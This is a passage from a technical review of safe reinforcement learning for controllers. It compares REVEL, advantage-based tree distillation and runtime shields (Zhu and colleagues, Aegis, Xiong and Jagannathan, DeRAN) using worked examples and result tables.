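In the third step, REVEL divides the state space into regions and fits a linear policy in each. It starts from coefficients already known to be safe and looks for a box around them in which every combination is safe. It searches the box for unsafe policies, trims them off, and repeats until a verifier can prove the rest is safe. It then moves the coefficients a small step towards better imitation. If the step leaves the box, REVEL moves them back to the nearest point inside, and then computes a new box.

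In the one-variable system, if REVEL's third step began at k = 0.3 with the faulty teacher that does nothing beyond x = 0.5, imitation would pull k down, but the proof would keep it from falling below 0.2. At that value, the policy would be barely safe and would perform poorly, because it would hold the state still instead of returning it to zero. The next round of reward training could then produce a better network to imitate.

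#### How close REVEL gets to the best program

Anderson and colleagues bound REVEL's regret, which is how much worse its programs are than the best program, averaged over all rounds. The bound is the sum of three parts. The first comes from random noise in the estimated reward gradients. It shrinks as the number of rounds grows, but not below a level set by errors in the imitation step. The second is the bias in the gradient estimates. The third grows with how often the program overrides the network, because the network learns nothing useful from a command it didn't choose.

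None of these errors builds up from round to round. PROPEL has a similar bound without the third part. Both bounds assume that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which keeps a search from getting stuck at a poor solution. Real control problems rarely satisfy this assumption, so the bounds are more useful for understanding what affects the result than for predicting it.

#### What REVEL achieved on ten problems

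Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with DDPG, whose reward included a penalty for safety violations, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO). The table shows the average number of violations per training run, and the share of REVEL's own computing time that went into finding safe programs:

| Problem | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL's time on safe programs |
|---|---|---|---|
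| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 74% |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| Road, 2D | 113 | 71 | 95% |
| Noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 | 93% |
| Noisy road, 2D | 107 | 0 | 97% |
| Obstacle | 12 | 1 | 87% |
| Obstacle 2 | 96 | 119 | 83% |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 8% |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 5% |
| Car racing | 4,956 | 22 | 79% |

REVEL's proofs rule out safety violations as long as the model is correct. This guarantee came with little loss of performance. REVEL did about as well as DDPG or better on seven of the ten problems, and only slightly worse on two of the others. It outperformed CPO on four and did slightly worse on two.

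REVEL did better on four problems than a version that kept its first safe program throughout, and by a wide margin on two of them, the noisy road and the mountain car. Both versions were safe, so the gain came from updating the program by imitating a network that reward had improved.

Some of the finished policies show the same difference. In the cruise control problem, where a car has to follow another as closely as possible, the DDPG and CPO policies braked too late and hit the car in front. The version with the fixed program braked early and left a large gap. REVEL's policy closed the gap faster and still stopped in time.

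REVEL needs a lot of computing. Anderson and colleagues report that it spent an average of 87 per cent of its time on safe programs, excluding the pendulum and cruise control problems, where the proofs were easy. The average over all ten problems is 71 per cent. The slowest problem, the noisy road in 2D, took about seven hours for safe programs and 16 minutes for training the network. An engineer also has to write the first safe program by hand, along with a piecewise linear model that covers the worst the environment can do. The safety properties covered a limited period of time.

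### Using the teacher's value estimates

Li and colleagues, whose decision trees maximise advantage, keep a fixed teacher but change what the student learns from it. Their starting point is an exact relationship between the total rewards of the two policies:

reward of student = reward of teacher + E[Σ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ)]

The states sₜ and actions aₜ come from the student's runs, and A is the advantage over the teacher. A student whose actions all had a positive advantage would outperform its teacher, a goal that behavioural cloning can't optimise for.

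The recorded states come from the teacher's runs, so Li and colleagues use them in place of the student's. This is a good approximation if the student visits similar states. A large tree usually does, but a small one may not, so one version of the method also penalises disagreement with the teacher.

The tests covered four standard tasks, a commercial fighting game and a driving simulator. The method earned more reward than behavioural cloning and produced policies that were more consistent with the teacher's. Both methods used the same kind of student and teacher, so the results compare reward and imitation as training signals fairly directly. They favour reward, but the information about reward came from the teacher's own value estimates, which an engineer who distrusts the teacher has some reason to distrust too.

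### Which signal does what

Linear policies can be trained using reward instead of a teacher's commands. RES, π-PRL and DiPRL often earned more reward than programs fitted to a teacher, and the quadrotor result shows that even a single linear formula can be trained this way. Zhu and colleagues' failed experiment is better read as a warning about strict limits and weak search methods. A teacher is still useful when it performs well and the student can imitate it closely, as on Acrobot.

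Neither signal makes a policy safe. Unsafe policies came out of imitation, out of reward with a safety penalty, and out of PROPEL's mixture of the two. In the methods with a guarantee, it comes from the proof, and they differ in when they apply it:

| Method | What reward does | What imitation does | What the proof does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | trains the teacher | guides the program's coefficients, with a penalty for unsafe states | accepts or rejects each program |
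| Aegis | adjusts the coefficients | nothing | decides when to stop |
| RES and DiPRL | trains the program | nothing | not used |
| LinCon | trains the formulas | nothing | checks the finished policy |
| Bosio and colleagues | tunes the numbers and ranks the programs | nothing | not used |
| PROPEL | improves a network around the program | turns the result back into a program | not used for safety |
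| REVEL | improves a network around the program | fits the next program | limits every change to the program |
| Li and colleagues | scores actions through the teacher's value estimates | keeps small trees near the teacher | not used |

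## Using the linear policy to correct the network at run time

A safety proof covers one particular policy in closed loop with a model of the system. In the one-variable example, x' = 1.2x + u, the teacher does nothing when |x| is above 0.5. The proof for the student, u = −0.62x, doesn't depend on the teacher's commands, so it would still be valid if the teacher were far worse.

The linear policy could replace the network entirely, but it usually takes longer to bring the system to rest. A runtime shield keeps both. At every tick the network proposes a command, and a short program either passes it on or replaces it with the linear policy's command. The main advantage, described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), is that the safety proof needs no assumptions about the network, so only the backup policy has to be simple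 enough to verify. The difficulty is choosing when to switch.

### Checking where the command leads

The shield of Zhu and colleagues looks one step ahead:

1. Use the model to predict the next state under the network's command.
2. If that state is inside the invariant proved for the linear policy, issue the network's command.
3. Otherwise, issue the linear policy's command.

The system starts inside the invariant. It executes a network command only if the next state would also be inside. Otherwise it uses the linear policy, which keeps the state inside. The state therefore never leaves the invariant, whatever the network outputs, and the linear policy takes over only in states that its proof covers.

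In the one-variable example, the invariant contains every state with |x| up to about 0.949. Starting from x = 0.6, the teacher lets the state drift to 0.864. The teacher's next command would take the state past the limit, so the shield issues −0.536 instead, which brings the state back to 0.501.

On the pendulum with the 30° limit, this shield prevented all 41 of the network's failures by overriding 414 of five million commands. With the looser 90° limit, it never intervened.

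The guarantee depends on how accurately the model predicts the next state. If outside disturbances can change the system's state, the shield also has to check every state they could lead to, as REVEL does. Zhu and colleagues' published pseudocode checks only one predicted state.

Several recent shields use similar rules. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses the same one, with a neural network as the certificate and an LQR policy, capped at the motor's limits, as the backup. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), an LQR policy takes over when the predicted value of a critical quantity, such as an angle, passes a threshold. The threshold is below the angle at which the motor reaches full power, so the backup can still push as hard as its formula requires. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews a more elaborate check, model predictive shielding,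 which simulates one step of the network followed by many steps of the backup. It allows the network's command if the whole path is safe and ends in a designated safe set. The backup doesn't have to be able to recover from every state, but the check needs more computation per command.

### Checking how far the command is from the linear one

At run time, Aegis computes the linear policy's command κ and compares it with the network's command c. If |c − κ| is greater than a threshold λ, Aegis issues κ. This check involves no prediction. For the quadcopter, κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω and λ = 0.59. For the pendulum, λ is about 0.22.

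A small threshold interrupts the network often, while a large one lets unsafe commands through. Shi and colleagues look for the λ that minimises

log(V + 1) − V*/(I + 1)

where V is the number of safety violations in simulated runs, I is the number of overrides, and V* is the number of overrides that actually prevented a violation. Scoring a threshold takes many runs, so they use Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a cheap statistical model to the scores found so far and uses it to pick the threshold with the largest expected improvement.

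The score favours thresholds without violations but doesn't rule out the others. With natural logarithms, one violation adds 0.69 to the score, and the second term can subtract almost 1. A threshold with one violation, where 95 per cent of overrides were necessary, would therefore beat one with no violations, where 20 per cent were necessary.

With the thresholds that Shi and colleagues chose, each of the eight systems had no unsafe runs in 1,000. This is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000 for each system. They repeated their experiments ten times, so if the repeats included this test, the upper limit is closer to 3 in 10,000. Their claim that the shields keep the systems safe "at all times" is stronger than these tests support.

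The proof for the linear policy applies only to runs that start inside the policy's maximal set and that the policy controls throughout, so it doesn't cover the corrected network. The threshold rule compares the two policies' commands without checking the state, so the network can drive the system to a state from which the linear policy can't recover, even if their commands never differ by more than λ.

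### How two safe policies can fail together

Take a system with two variables, x and y, which must both stay between −2 and 2. Each variable has its own command, which adds directly to its next value. Under the network, the system follows the stable matrix used in earlier examples:

x' = 0.5x + 2y, y' = 0.5y

Under the linear policy, the roles of the variables are reversed:

x' = 0.5x, y' = 2x + 0.5y

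Each policy alone is safe from every start with both variables between −0.75 and 0.75. Now add an Aegis-style shield with λ = 2, applied to the larger of the two differences in command, and start at (0.5, 0.5):

| In control | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | (1.25, 0.25) | (1.125, 0.125) |
| Linear policy alone | (0.25, 1.25) | (0.125, 1.125) |
| Network with threshold shield | (1.25, 0.25) | (0.625, 2.625), unsafe |

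At the start, the two commands differ by 1, so the shield lets the network's command through. At (1.25, 0.25) they differ by 2.5, so the linear policy takes over and pushes y past its limit. The shield has caused a failure that neither policy would have caused alone. Zhu and colleagues' rule would have blocked the first command because it leads to (1.25, 0.25), which is outside the linear policy's maximal set.

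Something similar probably happened when Shi and colleagues replaced their optimised thresholds with random ones. These are averages over the eight systems:

| Set-up | Unsafe runs out of 1,000 | Overrides | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 79 | none | none |
| Aegis | 0 | 313 | 1.28 s |
| Aegis with random thresholds | 117 | 642 | 3.99 s |

With random thresholds, the shielded networks failed more often than the networks alone. Shi and colleagues attribute this to thresholds that are too strict or too lenient, but neither extreme explains it. With an infinite threshold, only the network is used, which gave 79 unsafe runs, and with a threshold of zero, only the verified linear policy is used, which should give none. At some thresholds in between, switching between the two must therefore have caused additional unsafe runs. The shield's safety thus depends on the simulated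 runs used to set the threshold λ, even though the backup policy is verified.

A fix that needs little extra computation seems possible. The maximal set that Aegis computes during synthesis is a list of linear inequalities, so a shield could predict the next state with the linear model and check whether it satisfies them. This would be the rule of Zhu and colleagues with a flat-sided invariant, and it would be sound for the linear model.

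### A threshold with a proof behind it

It is also possible to prove a threshold safe. In the one-variable system, the LQR policy multiplies the state by 0.406 at each step. A network command that passes the check differs from the LQR command by at most λ, so

|x'| ≤ 0.406|x| + λ

The state can't leave the interval from −1 to 1 as long as λ is at most 0.594. A threshold of 0.22 would therefore make any network safe here, however badly it was trained. The argument treats the network's departure from the linear policy as a disturbance that the linear policy has to withstand. Aegis's maximal set doesn't account for disturbances, so it can't be used to derive such a threshold.

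The shield of Xiong and Jagannathan works much like this, although they don't describe it as a threshold. They verify a family of LQR policies against random noise of up to w' per step, which is larger than the real system's noise w. At run time, the shield predicts the next state under the network's command and under the linear policy's. It passes the network's command if the two predictions are close enough that the real noise can't carry the state outside the range allowed by w'. If the noise is symmetric, the largest permitted gap is w' − w. The shield also passes any command that is certain to lead back into the set of allowed starting states.

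The family contains ten policies, and a schedule fixed in advance picks one for each block of 100 steps. Choosing a policy by time suits systems that change over time, such as a drone in shifting wind. The proof covers only 500 or 1,000 steps, except where the set of reachable states stops growing.

The largest system they verified had 896 variables, and finding a verified combination of policies for it took 49 minutes on average. The method ran out of time with 1,792 variables. However, these large systems are stacks of smaller ones that don't interact, so the result is weaker evidence about a single machine with hundreds of interacting parts. The 896-variable system, for example, consists of 32 slightly different copies of a 28-variable helicopter model. In the same study, the tool of Zhu and colleagues found no verified program within an hour for 13 of 20 systems.

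Xiong and Jagannathan justify not distilling the backup from the network with a test on the pendulum. Of 50 linear policies fitted to networks trained only for safety, 35 passed verification. When the reward also encouraged the pendulum to keep moving, none of 50 passed.

They also kept the shield on during training. Training without it broke the safety limits on every system, including 1,437 times on the pendulum, while shielded training never did. The guarantee weakened when they set the noise higher than the policies could withstand. Raising w' on the pendulum from 0.015 to 0.0175 lowered the bound on the probability of safety to 0.97, and shielded training had 13 violations, compared with 1,890 without a shield.

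### Whether a backup that resembles the network interrupts it less

Zhu and colleagues expect a program fitted to the network to interrupt it rarely. This is plausible, because a program that moves the system along paths similar to the network's is likely to have an invariant that contains the network's paths. Their results on an 18-variable oscillator offer some support. The shield overrode the network 93,703 times in five million commands. About a quarter of these overrides were unnecessary, which they attribute to the safety penalty outweighing resemblance to the network in the search.

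Shi and colleagues ran both shields on the same eight networks. The table gives overrides in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps:

| System | Overrides, Zhu and colleagues | Overrides, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 296 | 232 |
| Pendulum, 1 m | 50 | 45 |
| Pendulum, 1.5 m | 211 | 120 |
| CartPole, smaller network | 1,941 | 1,133 |
| CartPole, larger network | 826 | 690 |
| Self-driving, wide road | 147 | 127 |
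| Self-driving, narrow road | 292 | 139 |
| Four-car platoon | 18 | 17 |
| Average | 473 | 313 |

Aegis interrupted the network less often than the other shield on every system, even though its linear policy was never fitted to the network. A larger share of its overrides were necessary, too. So a shield can interrupt the network rarely without a backup trained to imitate it. But the two shields also use different switching rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

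Resemblance matters more directly in Aegis, because its shield overrides the network exactly when the two commands differ by more than λ. On the shorter pendulum, the shield overrode the network 45 times in 1,000 runs, so in at least 955 runs the network's command stayed within 0.22 of the linear one. The two policies ended up similar without imitation, probably because they do the same job and a pendulum at rest needs almost no command. An engineer using Aegis might still gain by choosing the verified linear policy closest to the network.

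A linear policy that resembles a faulty network can also be worse at correcting it. In the one-variable example, the policy u = −0.62x is closer to the faulty teacher than u = −x is, and both can use the same invariant. From x = 0.6, the shield with u = −x overrides the teacher once, and the state drops to 0.17, where the teacher behaves well. With u = −0.62x, the first override brings the state only to 0.501, where the teacher again does nothing. The state drifts out and the shield pulls it back 43 times in 170 steps before it settles. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their eight-car platoon, where the network failed in 40 runs but the shield intervened 1,080 times. After each correction, the network proposed another unsafe command on the next step.

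The published override counts call for some caution. For a pendulum with the same limits and the same 41 failures, Zhu and colleagues reported 414 overrides, while Shi and colleagues counted 50 when they reran the same method. That difference is much larger than the one between the two methods. The figures for the longer pendulum are also hard to reconcile, because a shield has to intervene at least once in every run that would otherwise fail, yet Aegis overrode the network only 120 times, although the network had failed 166 times. Different random starts are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

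The small number of overrides also doesn't fit well with how much the networks slowed down. Aegis added about ten steps to the average time to settle, but at most about 30 per cent of the runs can have contained an override. Even at 30 per cent, those runs would have needed about 35 extra steps each on average. Shi and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. A cleaner test of whether the backup's resemblance to the network matters would use the same switching rule to compare a backup fitted to the network with one that was not.

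### Time and memory

A shield runs at every tick, so it adds to the running time even if it never intervenes. Zhu and colleagues' shields increased running time by 2 to 10 per cent on 14 of their 15 systems and by 21 per cent on the oscillator. Higher-degree certificates allow larger invariants and so fewer overrides, but they take longer to evaluate. For the self-driving car, going from degree 4 to degree 8 reduced overrides by 4 per cent and raised the added time from 7 to 27 per cent.

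Aegis replaces the prediction and the polynomial with a weighted sum and a comparison. For the four-car platoon, which has seven inputs, a full fourth-degree polynomial has 330 terms, while Aegis's linear policy has 28 coefficients for all four commands together. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Aegis added an average of 1.28 seconds and 0.85 megabytes, compared with 2.76 seconds and 3.34 megabytes for the other shield. It was faster on all eight systems, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3. Aegis uses less time and memory partly because it leaves out the check that the other shield's soundness depends on.

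Repeated corrections can also take longer than repairing the controller. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares a shield with a method that repairs the certified system once for each new obstacle. Over 200 runs in one setting, repair took 95.7 seconds in total and every run succeeded. The shield took 573.2 seconds and succeeded in 97 per cent of runs, because it had to handle the same obstacles again in each run. ReachECO, the repair method from *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, avoids this repeated work because its corrections are already part of the verified controller.

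### Correcting the student instead of the network

A shield can also supervise a distilled policy. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents DeRAN, which controls 5G radio networks. One of its tasks is dividing a cell's capacity between three classes of traffic. The student consists of three short formulas over quantities an operator would recognise, such as channel quality and load. It replaces the neural teacher during operation.

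Lu and colleagues fit the formulas only to match the teacher, then enforce the network's constraints in two stages. The first applies fixed rules, such as rescaling the three shares to add up to the whole capacity. The second estimates the risk that the corrected decision will miss a service target. If the risk is too high, the system reuses a past decision that worked in the most similar recorded situation.

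They tested DeRAN on a live indoor network with 14 phones. The table shows how often phones missed their targets:

| Controller | Data rate too low | Delay too long |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| Student without corrections | 17.6% | 15.8% |
| Student with fixed rules only | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| Student with reused decisions only | 12.0% | 5.9% |
| Student with both | 3.6% | 0.6% |

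The uncorrected student missed its targets far more often than its teacher, so most of its failures came from distillation and not from copying the teacher's mistakes. With both corrections, it did better than the teacher on both targets but earned 78 per cent of the teacher's reward. Lu and colleagues did not apply the same corrections to the teacher, which might also have improved with them.

Fixed rules can exactly enforce a limit such as total capacity. The service targets are not guaranteed, because the risk estimate comes from a small neural network trained on past records, and a decision that worked before can fail in a situation that only looks similar.
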